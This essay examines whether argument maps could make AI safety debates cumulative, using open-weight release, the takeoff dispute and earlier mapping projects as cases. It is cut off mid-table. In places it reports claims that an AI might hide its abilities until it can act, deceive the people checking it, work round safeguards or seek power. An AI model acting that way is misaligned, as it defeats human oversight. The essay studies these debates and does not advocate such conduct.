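# Can argument mapping make AI safety disagreements cumulative rather than cyclical?

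## What is an argument map, and what would make a disagreement cumulative?

An argument map is a diagram or database in which each claim is a separate item and labelled links show which claims support or attack others. Teachers use these maps to train students in reasoning, and designers have used them to record the reasons for their design choices. Some people in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, suspect that its debates are cyclical, meaning that people repeat the same arguments and replies without referring to earlier exchanges or settling anything. They would like the debates to be cumulative, with each round starting from what earlier rounds established. A shared argument map is one proposed way to achieve this.

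### The parts of a map

A claim is a single statement that a person can agree or disagree with. In *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, Davies, Barnett and van Gelder tell students to put one complete sentence in each box and to leave out words like "because", since the links between boxes show how the claims are related. A reason is a set of claims that together support another claim, and an objection is a set that together count against one. Claims that need each other to support or count against another claim are co-premises. Davies and colleagues hold that every argument has at least two co-premises, though speakers usually leave one unstated.

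Unspoken premises matter because critics often object to them. Suppose someone argues that a lab should not publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model) because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. One critic answers that newer training methods make safeguards hard to remove. This is an objection to a premise, because if the critic is right, the stated reason is false. Another critic grants that safeguards are easy to remove but points out that equally capable models are already free to download, so the release would change little. This is an objection to an inference, because the critic accepts the stated reason but denies that the conclusion follows from it.

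Austhink's *Mapping Inference Objections*, a 2006 tutorial from the company behind the mapping program Rationale, treats an objection to an inference as an objection to a premise that nobody has written down yet. The mapper writes out all the co-premises, finds the one that the objection undermines, and attaches the objection to it. If the objection undermines none of them, it may be irrelevant.

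### One question in three notations

The debate over whether to publish model weights is a convenient example because the main arguments are already in print. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that some safety research needs direct access to the weights, and that open weights spread the capacity to build and govern AI beyond a few firms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, covers the main worries, which are that users can remove the safeguards and that nobody can recall weights once they are public. It also describes staged release to progressively larger groups, a middle course that gives testers time to find flaws before the model is widely available. *Beyond the Binary* (2026)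 defends a similar tiered system that allows release where access is safe and delays it otherwise.

The sixth argument concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If comparable models are available, the addition is small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents this idea along with the reply that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large one.

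Kunz and Rittel (1970), in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems*, proposed the Issue-Based Information System, or IBIS, as an aid to political planning. In their abstract, which the CogNexus Institute reprints, they offer it as a guide to the "identification, structuring, and settling of issues". People attach answers to a question, and arguments to the answers:

- Question: Should the lab publish this model's weights?
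  - Answer: Yes, publish them.
    - For: Some safety research needs direct access to the weights.
    - For: Open weights spread power beyond a few firms.
    - Against: Users can remove the safeguards.
      - Against this: Comparable models are already free to download, so the release adds little risk.
        - Against this: Small increases add up over many releases.
    - Against: Nobody can recall published weights.
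  - Answer: No, let people use the model only through the lab's own servers.
    - Against: Power stays with a few firms.
  - Answer: Release the weights in stages, to larger and larger groups.
    - For: Testers can find flaws before everyone has the model.

A newcomer can read this list in a minute, and anyone can add a line without training in logic. All the answers appear side by side, and a new question, such as what counts as a comparable model, can branch off wherever it comes up. The weaknesses are harder to see. The point about power appears twice, once for publishing and once against withholding, and no link shows that the two lines make the same point. No line explains why removable safeguards should count against publishing. Versions of IBIS also differ on whether one argument can reply to another. Noble and Rittel (1988), in *Issue-Based Information Systems for Design*, let an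 argument attack another argument, as in the list above. *Argumentation-based Design Rationale* (Stumpf, 1997) describes a version in which arguments attach only to answers. In that version, the point about comparable models would have to become another argument for publishing, and a reader could no longer see what it was a reply to.

QOC (Questions, Options, Criteria) dates from around 1991 and starts with what a good answer should achieve. The mapper lists the options and the criteria, then assesses every option against every criterion. In the grid below, a plus means the option does well on the criterion, a minus means it does badly, and a question mark means none of the six arguments covers that pairing.

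| Criterion | Publish | Keep private | Release in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers can study the weights | + | − | ? |
| Power spreads beyond a few firms | + | − | ? |
| Malicious users gain little new help | − | ? | ? |
| The lab can reverse its decision | − | + | ? |
| Testers find flaws before wide release | − | ? | + |

The repeated point about power is now a single row. The gaps are useful too. Six of the fifteen cells are open, most of them under staged release, which looked like a tidy compromise in the IBIS list. The open cell for malicious users under "keep private" shows that the list left out theft of the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, stolen weights would pose much the same dangers as published ones, although its contributors knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

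Stumpf saw the same contrast when working through a real design, the beach house that the computer scientist Fred Brooks planned in 1974. QOC led the designer to compare alternatives early, while IBIS led the designer to follow one line of thought in depth. QOC loses the back-and-forth, so the whole dispute over marginal risk is reduced to one minus sign. Users can attach arguments to support an assessment, but the grid has no place for the order in which people made their points, or for how much each criterion should weigh.

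The third notation maps premises and conclusions. Writers often trace it to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in 1958 gave the name "warrant" to whatever licenses the step from evidence to claim. Davies and colleagues give it a longer ancestry: Richard Whately's logic textbook of 1826, John Henry Wigmore's charts of legal evidence from 1913, Monroe Beardsley's numbered diagrams of 1950, and then Stephen Thomas, who in 1973 added premises that work only together and so made room for hidden ones. Here is the safeguards argument in that form:

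- Conclusion: The lab should not publish this model's weights.
  - Premise 1: If the lab publishes the weights, people can remove the safeguards.
  - Premise 2: If people can remove the safeguards, malicious users will get much more help than they can get already.
  - Premise 3: The lab should not publish the weights if malicious users will then get much more help than they can get already.
    - Objection to premise 2: Comparable models are already free to download.

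Two rules from Davies and colleagues helped find the missing premises. Under the "Rabbit Rule", every term in the conclusion must also appear in a premise, so some premise has to mention what the lab should not publish. Under the "Holding Hands Rule", a term that appears in a premise but not in the conclusion must appear in another premise, which is why premises 2 and 3 share the phrase about malicious users.

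The marginal-risk objection now has an exact target, premise 2. The reply that small increases add up looked like an ordinary rejoinder in the IBIS list, but it has no such target and does not defend premise 2. Someone who makes this reply is objecting to judging each release by itself, and may well think premise 2 is false. They need a new argument with a different third premise, perhaps that a lab should not contribute to a large joint rise in risk. The two sides could repeat these points for years without noticing that the reply addresses a different question.

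That precision takes work, because somebody had to turn one line of IBIS into three premises and choose their wording. The map also has a single conclusion, so staged release needs a separate map, and the benefits of openness can appear in this one only as objections.

### Cruxes

None of these notations marks which argument anyone's opinion depends on. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. Suppose Ines wants the lab to publish its model's weights and Karl does not. Ines would switch sides if she learned that free models give a malicious user far less help than this one could, and Karl would switch if he learned that they already give as much. The claim "free models already offer comparable help" is then a double crux, because they disagree about it and it is a crux for both. That nobody can recall published weights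 is a good argument against publishing, but it is not a crux for Ines, because she has always accepted it and still wants to publish.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) developed double crux for its reasoning workshops. It counts finding a double crux as progress even before anyone changes their mind, because the two people now agree on what the answer depends on. For Ines and Karl, the crux is true exactly when the lab should publish, so it restates their disagreement in a form that is easier to check. Some evidence already exists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind frontier proprietary ones. This suggests that Karl may be right about a frontier lab's newest model and that Ines may be right about the same model a year later, a difference in timing that their argument had ignored.

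Real opinions are often more complicated than this. CFAR's own account allows for a person with eight considerations, any five of which would be enough to support their opinion, so they may have no single crux.

### What cumulation would look like

People can call a debate cumulative simply because they enjoyed it, so it helps to name things that an outsider could count.

The plainest sign of a cumulative disagreement is that people mark points as settled or withdrawn. IBIS has allowed this from the start, and in the version Stumpf describes, one question can also replace another, so the map records how a dispute narrows. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991) reports Rittel's own view that there are no objective criteria for settling design disputes, and that closing them is a matter of judgement and politics. A "settled" label alone is therefore weak evidence.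 It is more informative with a name, a date, the grounds, and a note of what would reopen the matter. Tse and colleagues come close to this practice when they leave loss-of-control risks out of their framework on the ground that no substantial evidence shows open release making those risks worse. They commit to adding the risks if such evidence appears.

New arguments can also be counted. If a round of debate contains N arguments, and K of them appeared in no earlier round, the share of new arguments is K/N. If three of twenty arguments are new, the share is 15%. A cyclical dispute should have a low share round after round, with nothing resolved in between. The share is misleading on its own, though, because a low one may only mean that an old argument is sound and still unanswered, and a high one may only mean that people have changed the subject. Someone also has to decide when two differently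 worded arguments are the same.

A better test is whether later texts address earlier replies. The reply to the marginal-risk argument has been in print since at least February 2026. An author who argues in 2027 only that comparable models already exist is repeating the argument without addressing that reply. Adding that defences improve faster than the risks accumulate would advance the dispute, even if the claim turned out to be false. One could collect the later texts that use an argument with a known reply and count how many address the reply. This sign is the closest of those discussed here to the definition of a cumulative disagreement, and it does not require anyone to concede.

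The last sign is that stated credences (degrees of belief given as probabilities) change in response to evidence. Say Ines puts 80% on the claim that free models already offer comparable help, and Karl puts 20% on it. The lab then runs a test, and the best free model does almost as well as the new one on the tasks that worry them both. If Ines then goes to 90% and Karl to 70%, the evidence has changed their views, but not if neither moves or if both had already drifted to those numbers before the test.

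A dispute can be cumulative even if Karl and Ines never agree. Karl might accept the test result and still oppose publishing, because he now cares most about risks that add up over many releases. That would mean the claim about free models was never quite his crux, and he and Ines would be as far apart on the decision as before. Their dispute would still have progressed, because they would have an agreed fact and a sharper question about how far a lab must answer for its share of a joint risk. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers a "common baseline" even though its contributors disagree about how fast AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards are enough. Agreement can also come without cumulative progress, for instance when the dissenters get tired and leave.

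### The hypothesis and its three links

The strongest case for a shared record is that people repeat arguments about AI because they don't know the replies, and that a record would stop this. Replies to any well-known argument are scattered over papers, forum comments, talks and private documents. Someone who makes the argument in good faith cannot find them all, and neither can readers, so nobody notices or objects when the author misses one. If the argument were kept in one place with its replies attached, the next author would see the best reply before publishing, and if she ignored it, any reader could point to the entry. Noble and Rittel hoped for something similar when they praised IBIS for its transparency, by which they meant that observers as well as participants could trace a decision back through its steps.

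The hypothesis holds only if people make the record, consult it, and change what they argue as a result.

The person who does the work of making an argument map is seldom the one who benefits. Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues, who had spent years building mapping tools, concluded in *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale* (2005) that no designer will enter good reasoning purely to help an unknown person at some unknown later time.

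Recording an argument doesn't ensure that people will consult the record. Buckingham Shum and colleagues recall that the early builders of these systems pictured a "skeletal group memory" from which people could reconstruct what had led to a decision. For that memory to help in an argument, a newcomer has to know it exists, think to look, and find the right entry under wording someone else chose.

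An author can find the right source and still leave out important conditions on its claims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. Nine months later, Tse and colleagues cited the report for the claim that the benefits may outweigh the added risk. They left out both conditions in a document about frontier models, though they later discuss the dangers of those models at length. An argument map that listed each condition as a separate premise might have kept them attached to the claim, but a busy author might still have copied only the claim.

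## Do AI safety disagreements really go round in circles?

Complaints about repetition are easy to find. *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography*, a 2020 post by a longtime reader about AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), describes most arguments in the field as "familiar at best, rehashed at worst". The post was groundwork for a map of those arguments, intended to reduce research debt, the extra work newcomers face when nobody has gathered and explained what earlier researchers worked out.

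A year later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, made the same complaint less patiently. In a published chat with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, he wrote that an essay by Christiano revived arguments from 2008 that events had since refuted. He predicted that another such essay would follow in three months because there was "an infinite well of them".

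Both complaints are weaker evidence than they look. Anyone who has read about a field for years, whether chemistry or AI safety, will find most of a new text familiar. The main frustration in the 2020 post was instead that research groups rarely explained why their chosen problems mattered. Its reading list even includes an article by Tom Adamczewski on how the case for AI risk had changed. The case in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* relied on a sudden jump in capability, but later versions did not. Yudkowsky was a party to the dispute, so people who had read his replies and remained unconvinced would have looked to him much like people going round in circles.

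The case for calling these debates cyclical therefore rests on testimony and case history. Establishing how common repetition is would take a systematic count, but we can use dated texts to trace what happened to particular arguments. The dispute over how abruptly AI capability will grow is a good one to trace because it has run for eighteen years and both sides have written a lot about it.

### Eighteen years of arguing about takeoff

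In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether one self-improving AI would get far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours. They called this "foom", though the more common word for the period of rapid growth is "takeoff". They debated it again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, and LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists a further post by Hanson from 2014.

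*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes both men at length. Yudkowsky based his case on self-improvement, the gulf between chimpanzees and humans, and algorithms. He thought algorithms mattered so much more than computing power that a desktop computer from 1996 might be able to run a human-level mind. Hanson expected progress to come from hardware and large stores of knowledge. He thought AI projects would borrow from one another, so the whole economy would speed up together. He also thought scanned human brains running on computers were slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to arrive first, and he saw promise in Cyc, a vast database of facts entered by hand.

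Some positions shifted even in the early years. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc might hold too little information or hold it in the wrong format, and Yudkowsky had granted that chess programs benefited from shared techniques. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report on how much extra capability each investment in intelligence brings. The mathematician Haggstrom (2013) thought it repeated many points from the debate, but more rigorously and with quite a few new insights. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the whole exchange, along with the report, a transcript of the 2011 debate and a summary by Kaj Sotala. The dispute has therefore had a record of some 700 pages since its fifth year.

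Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added others. His case no longer relied on brain emulation, which had advanced much more slowly than machine learning. He also made a testable prediction that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

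The essay also answered nine arguments for an abrupt takeoff. On chimpanzees, Christiano argued that evolution had never selected them for science or technology, so a small change could unlock a lot of unused potential. He argued that AI companies will pick up such easy gains early because they constantly select for usefulness. Whether or not he was right, he was responding to the 2008 argument and did more than repeat Hanson's side of it.

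Yudkowsky answered the essay section by section in September 2021. He returned to chimpanzees, self-improvement and historical leaps such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane, but he also responded to the essay's reply. He argued that humans did not evolve to do nuclear physics, yet the abilities that evolution selected for chipping handaxes proved general enough for it, so small changes that open many domains at once must be possible. He added that a smooth trend might never show up in economic figures, because regulators hold back useful products and an AI able to hide its abilities would do so until it could act. As new evidence, he cited the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2, which he counted as sudden leaps. Christiano answered that Go had attracted little investment before DeepMind arrived, and that leaps would be rarer in an industry that had already spent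 trillions.

Christiano and Yudkowsky answered each other directly on self-improvement. Christiano argued in his essay that some AI will be mediocre at improving itself before any AI is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a tiny change in input can make a very large difference to the output, as in a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each neutron sets off 0.999 further ones on average but grows without limit if each sets off 1.001. Christiano then proposed watching for the point at which AI doubles the speed of AI research as a whole. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure this and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be.

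Astral Codex Ten found the chat disappointing because Christiano and Yudkowsky spent most of it trying to work out where they differed. Christiano expected steady growth, and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until everyone suddenly died, so their forecasts were the same until that point. Three months later they found something to bet on, whether an AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, and Yudkowsky came out ahead. But Astral Codex Ten had not worked out how the bet related to takeoff. The bet was not a crux for either man, although it had a resolution criterion, a statement fixed in advance of what would settle it.

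The other conversations of that autumn have the same mixture. When Christiano and Yudkowsky talked again, Yudkowsky volunteered one result as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. He then said that another, a system that reportedly learned Atari games from very little play, would refute Christiano's view if it held up. Yudkowsky's disagreement with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, was more basic. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, Yudkowsky defended recursive self-improvement as an abstraction that applies to the real world, while Ngo thought it wrong or at least much messier to apply. A better estimate of how fast self-improvement will go won't help someone who agrees with Ngo until that question is settled.

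People could not agree on who had won the first round. In 2021 Yudkowsky declared Hanson's expectations refuted. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* favours Yudkowsky on Cyc and brain emulation, but Hanson on whether AI systems can share knowledge, whether one project's improvements help others, and how much computing power matters. Overall it puts Hanson slightly ahead. The reviewer found it painful to search 700 pages for clear predictions, and noticed that people misremembered what the two men had said. For example, Astral Codex Ten's account has Hanson expecting a gradual change over decades or centuries, whereas the review finds that both men expected very fast growth once machine intelligence existed. A central question between them was how much of that growth would happen in one place.

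In 2025 *Foom & Doom 1* revived the claim that AI takeoff would be sharp and localised, along with the phrase "brain in a box in a basement" from the Jane Street debate. The claim was narrower this time, because the post expects the leap to come from a new and far more efficient kind of AI rather than from today's language models. The post also answers a Christiano-style objection, that somebody would already have found such an AI, and refers readers to the 2021 exchange for it. It lists inventions that could have come years earlier, repeating Yudkowsky's 2021 example of Bitcoin and adding others such as wheeled suitcases. A cumulative dispute needs people to cite earlier exchanges and add to them in this way, though a commenter objected that the post had not put the argument quite right.

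By November 2026, somebody had drawn at least part of Yudkowsky's missing graph. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly four-fifths of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is the same sort of quantity Christiano had meant, but for one company rather than the whole field. A stage of mediocre self-improvement does seem to exist, as Christiano said it would, but it may turn out to be very short, which would support Yudkowsky's side.

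In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. If that happened and world output then doubled within a year, his 2018 prediction would be false, because no four-year doubling would have come first. Astral Codex Ten reports that he already gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance at the time of the earlier debate.

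The takeoff dispute is less circular than Yudkowsky's well metaphor suggests. Old arguments returned, but usually with a new reply, and some points disappeared for good. For most of the dispute's history, though, the participants had no agreed way to settle a point.

### Timelines, where views have moved

Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone, and people revise them in public. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had found the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. He then checked them against METR's measurements, in which the length of task that AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 the year before. Progress was faster, but there was no very large jump.

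The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, routinely checks its forecasts against events and revises them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened. The project then published revised forecasts in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and the November post that used METR's estimate.

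| 2026 | What the forecast concerns | Stated view |
|---|---|---|
| February | Measured progress against the scenario | About 65% of the predicted pace, later corrected to about 75% |
| April | AI coders that a lab would sooner keep than its human software engineers | Daniel Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid 2028 |
| August | Mainly the same milestone | Slightly earlier than before |
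| November | AI researchers that a lab would prefer to the best human team without AI | Kokotajlo had given even odds before 2029; all the authors now think 2027 likely, barring a deliberate slowdown |

The milestone changes between August and November, so the rows do not form a single series. But the November revision clearly responds to evidence, because the forecasters had published a model that could be proved wrong. Even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times by then. When METR's report came out, they changed their forecasts and began listing possible reasons the model had failed. They had already added new methods in August, partly because nobody could say what length of task would correspond to a fully automated coder.

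Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, was less impressed. He thought many of the people who revised their forecasts that month were making up for earlier failures to do so, since AI companies had been describing their own acceleration for some time. A team can also correct itself more easily than opponents can converge. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Kokotajlo together with the more sceptical Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil at around 20%. They agreed on more than Patel had expected, and both made predictions for 2027. Erdil predicted, among other things, robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

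That gap is wide, but it is between two numbers with a date attached, which Yudkowsky and Christiano had great trouble producing in 2021. Timeline forecasters get new measurements every few months, while people who argue about takeoff have had to wait for takeoff to begin.

### Why old arguments return

The obvious explanation is that newcomers have not read the old exchanges. Few people will read 700 pages before writing a blog post, and anyone looking for the best reply to the chimpanzee argument would also need the texts from 2018 and 2021. This is the problem a shared record could help with most. The 2013 collection shows that an archive alone is not enough, but it does not test whether a map arranged by claim would work.

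But ignorance cannot explain why two experts, Yudkowsky and Christiano, returned to old analogies in 2021. Yudkowsky's 2013 report had already listed most of the analogies on both sides and concluded that they conflicted too much to settle the matter. Astral Codex Ten calls this habit "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own. Yudkowsky had written the objection to this habit himself, so it is hard to see what he would have learned from a database entry.

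A lack of evidence explains this better. Issawiki's *List of disagreements in AI safety* says that the takeoff debate draws on very few examples, mainly chimpanzees and AlphaGo, and often comes down to differences in intuition that are hard for others to change. People with no new evidence will repeat themselves. A record can keep predictions in a form that someone can score later, though it cannot supply the missing evidence. The dispute over who won the 2008 debate suggests that keeping such a record would have been worth the effort.

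Some arguments recur because their terms are unclear. Christiano used "slow takeoff" for a world in which AI has large effects before superintelligence arrives, and Yudkowsky called the framing disingenuous. "Timelines" is also ambiguous. Mowshowitz lists six things that people may be counting down to, from the arrival of a system with certain abilities to everyone's death. Issawiki credits David Manheim with suggesting that some or most disagreements in the field are confusions of this kind. A record could fix these fairly easily by requiring a definition with every claim, but people who agree on a definition can still disagree about whether the thing defined matters. Yudkowsky was happy to argue against the four-year doubling of economic output as Christiano had defined it, but he thought output was the wrong thing to watch.

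Finally, audiences change. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) went through his audience's objections to his essay predicting superintelligence by 2030. One reader had asked whether he had a real job in which he used AI. A sponsor's notice in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026) announced that Jane Street planned to return to the foom question with a new panel in October 2026, fifteen years after it hosted Hanson and Yudkowsky.

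Arguing the case again can change minds. After the 2021 exchange, the probability of Christiano's version of a gradual takeoff on the forecasting site Metaculus fell by about 4%, to 69%. In a small reader survey, the median moved from 5 to 7 on a scale where 9 meant full agreement with Yudkowsky. A record could spare speakers some preparation, but people new to the question still need someone to make the argument to them. A count of repeated arguments should separate these occasions from exchanges between specialists, or ordinary teaching will look like a failure to make progress.

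## What maps of the AI debate have been made, and what became of them?

The 700-page Hanson-Yudkowsky collection presents the arguments in the order the two men made them. Others have tried arranging arguments about AI by claim. The most thorough of these attempts is also the oldest, predating the foom debate by ten years.

### Robert Horn's wall charts

Robert Horn, a political scientist at Stanford University, wanted to see whether anyone could map the whole of a very large argument. He chose the debate Alan Turing started in 1950 about whether computers can think. In *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate*, Horn (1998) imagined Turing coming back to ask whether he had been right. Nobody could have answered quickly, because the debate was spread over almost 300 journals and books.

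One of Horn's three co-authors, Jeffrey Yoshimi, worked on the maps from 1992 to 1997. Yoshimi (2004) recalled in *Mapping the Structure of Debate* that the team read over 400 articles and books and extracted 801 arguments by more than 380 authors. Horn, Yoshimi and Deering (1997) had reported almost 600 arguments, so the maps grew by about a third towards the end. The team sorted the arguments into 77 regions, such as "Can Computers Have Free Will?", and printed them on seven sheets, each three feet by four.

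Each box on the charts summarises one argument, usually with its author's name. Arrows between boxes are labelled "supported by", "disputed by", or "interpreted as", the last for a reply that recasts the earlier claim. Horn started from Toulmin's scheme but put evidence and warrants inside the boxes to avoid a tangle of arrows. As a result, a reader can see that one argument disputes another but not which premise it attacks. Yoshimi later proposed a stricter test, in which one argument disputes another if its conclusion denies some statement in the other, if it is relevant, and if its author meant it as a reply. Suppose someone argues that a computer can think if it passes Turing's conversation test. The reply that computers can't be creative fails Yoshimi's test because it does not address whether a computer that passes can think.

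Horn's team had eleven rules for choosing arguments. It used only published arguments and excluded emails and online discussion groups, where it thought people were still working out their positions. It preferred the earliest or best-known version of an argument, left out tentative claims and heavy formalism, and kept a few outrageous claims for fun. Excluding online discussions would not suit AI safety, because Yudkowsky and Christiano did much of their arguing in a chat.

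The team also left out redundant exchanges, so the charts cannot show how often people repeated themselves, but an author can still use them to check whether an argument is new. Horn noted a change of mind if the author had published it. Yoshimi holds that a debate map need not include concessions and retractions because they add no new argument. Leaving them out is reasonable if the map is only meant to show the arguments, but a record of progress has to include them.

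The people in the debate contributed only through their publications, and the mapmakers took no side. Horn says many scholars looked at the charts and asked, "So, what's the answer?"

Horn quotes a graduate student who thought the charts would have saved 500 hours of reading in the first year. Saygin (2001) reviewed them for a journal on minds and machines in *Review of Horn, R. et.al. Mapping Great Debates*, and the Open University's *Work on Robert Horn's "Great Debate" Map* describes a project to rebuild them in a newer mapping tool. In November 2007 the debate-mapping site DebateGraph put them online, with Horn's approval, for anyone to edit. DebateGraph's announcement, *Can computers think?*, acknowledged that a small team had needed years to make the printed version and that the debate had continued since. The first person to comment, a self-described hardline Wittgensteinian, thought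 virtually all the boxes were confused. This evidence suggests that students and other mapmakers used the charts, but it doesn't show whether anyone in the debate argued differently because of them.

### A list, a diagram and an outline

AI safety researchers began mapping their own arguments in 2019. That January, Richard Ngo published "Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety", a prose list without links. *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography* gives its six categories: systems that maximise a goal are dangerous; it is hard to give an AI the goal one intends ("target loading"); AI built with current methods may be hard to align; humans themselves are unsafe with great power; people may misuse AI; and anything with such a large impact deserves attention. The list recorded only Ngo's own views, which had shifted within about two years, but other mapmakers used it. The next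 map includes a box called "target loading fails", and Ngo commented on a draft of that map.

That map is a diagram which Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published in August 2019. Its notes describe fifteen hypotheses, each phrased as a question, and arrows connect these to research agendas, to scenarios and to ways that things could go wrong. Cottier and Shah included an idea if it bore closely on AI systems working against humans and if someone had explained it well enough to make it plausible. They left out premises that they thought the field already accepted. Eight people commented on drafts, including Eric Drexler, whose work was one of the subjects. One chain runs as follows:

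1. **Incentive for agentive AGI?** AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant mental work. The question is whether building it as a single goal-directed agent gives a worthwhile advantage. Drexler had argued that AI could instead develop as a large collection of specialised services.
2. **Agentive AGI?** If there is such an advantage, the first AGI is more likely to be best understood as a single agent with unbounded goals. A "no" at the first step doesn't settle this one, because such agents might also arise by accident from something people build for another purpose.
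3. **Inconspicuous failure?** If the first AGI is such an agent, a catastrophic failure may be overwhelmingly hard to anticipate. An agent that meets a safeguard looks for the nearest way round it, and it may have reason to deceive the people checking it.
4. **Near proof-level assurance of alignment.** If nobody can see the failure coming, developers need something close to a proof that the system is safe before they run it.

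Someone who answers "no" at the second or third step has more reason to favour correcting mistakes as they appear instead. That approach needs time for trial and error, so it also depends on AI not improving in a sudden jump. The chain thus connects a dispute about research priorities to the takeoff dispute, a link that few readers of either would work out from the separate texts. Some arrows are also labelled with a third answer, "defer". Some people think the second question can't be answered yet because the notion of an agent is too vague.

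Cottier and Shah warn that the arrows in their diagram show "flows of evidence or soft relations, not absolute logical implications", and that the diagram is "neither comprehensive nor sufficiently nuanced to capture everyone's views". They also caution readers about the reasoning written beside an arrow: "you may disagree with it, so don't blindly follow the arrow!" They call the second question a strong crux, but the diagram doesn't record anyone's answers, so a reader can't check whose crux it is.

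The comments on the diagram show that people who make a map can soon forget the reasons behind it. One reader asked why an arrow ran from goal-directed AI to humans being outcompeted economically. Cottier replied that he had not written the reason down in detail and, some months later, couldn't "be certain of the original reason." He then suggested a new one. In October 2021 another reader, who had started turning the diagram into a model with probabilities, asked whether it was still relevant to anyone's plans and whether a newer version existed.

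Issa Rice's list of disagreements, on Issawiki, is a nested outline. It starts with the questions that matter most for decisions, such as when AGI will arrive, and puts under each the smaller questions that would together answer it. Rice also considered collecting only the innermost questions and treating them as the cruxes, since their answers would determine the rest. An outline has to repeat a question wherever it matters, so the question of whether people can understand intelligence well appears under timelines, under the probability of doom and under one line of research. The IBIS list of arguments about open weights had the same problem with the subject of power. Rice sometimes says who holds which view, but often as a guess. For instance, Rice writes that Yudkowsky is "much more worried about the accidents" than about misuse, but puts "i think" in front. The outline is unfinished and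 ends with links that Rice still meant to go through.

Besides its reading list, the 2020 cartography post promised a more ambitious interactive map, in which a user could start from a research project, keep asking why it mattered, and see what would happen if a premise failed. The map was also meant to show, among other things, which events would make a given line of work irrelevant. The author invited researchers to get in touch, and added work on AI debate to the list when a commenter noticed it was missing. Eight later posts and comments link to the reading list, including a 2023 review of research agendas, but none of them is the promised map.

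### Six premises and twelve reviewers

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) was more influential, though it made a single argument rather than mapping the field. It broke the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

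He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. The probability that all six are true is then their product:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

With Carlsmith's numbers this is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%.

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked, then asked reviewers to assess the report and give their own numbers. Twelve agreed to have their reviews published. The table compares Carlsmith's figures with those of four of them: the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad, an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, and Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project.

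| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith | His running product | Wallace | Engineer | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 10% | 90% | 75% | 77% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 30% | 80% | 0.1% | 75% |
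| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 95% | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| 5. This grows until almost all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% | 75% | 90% | 0.5% | 95% |
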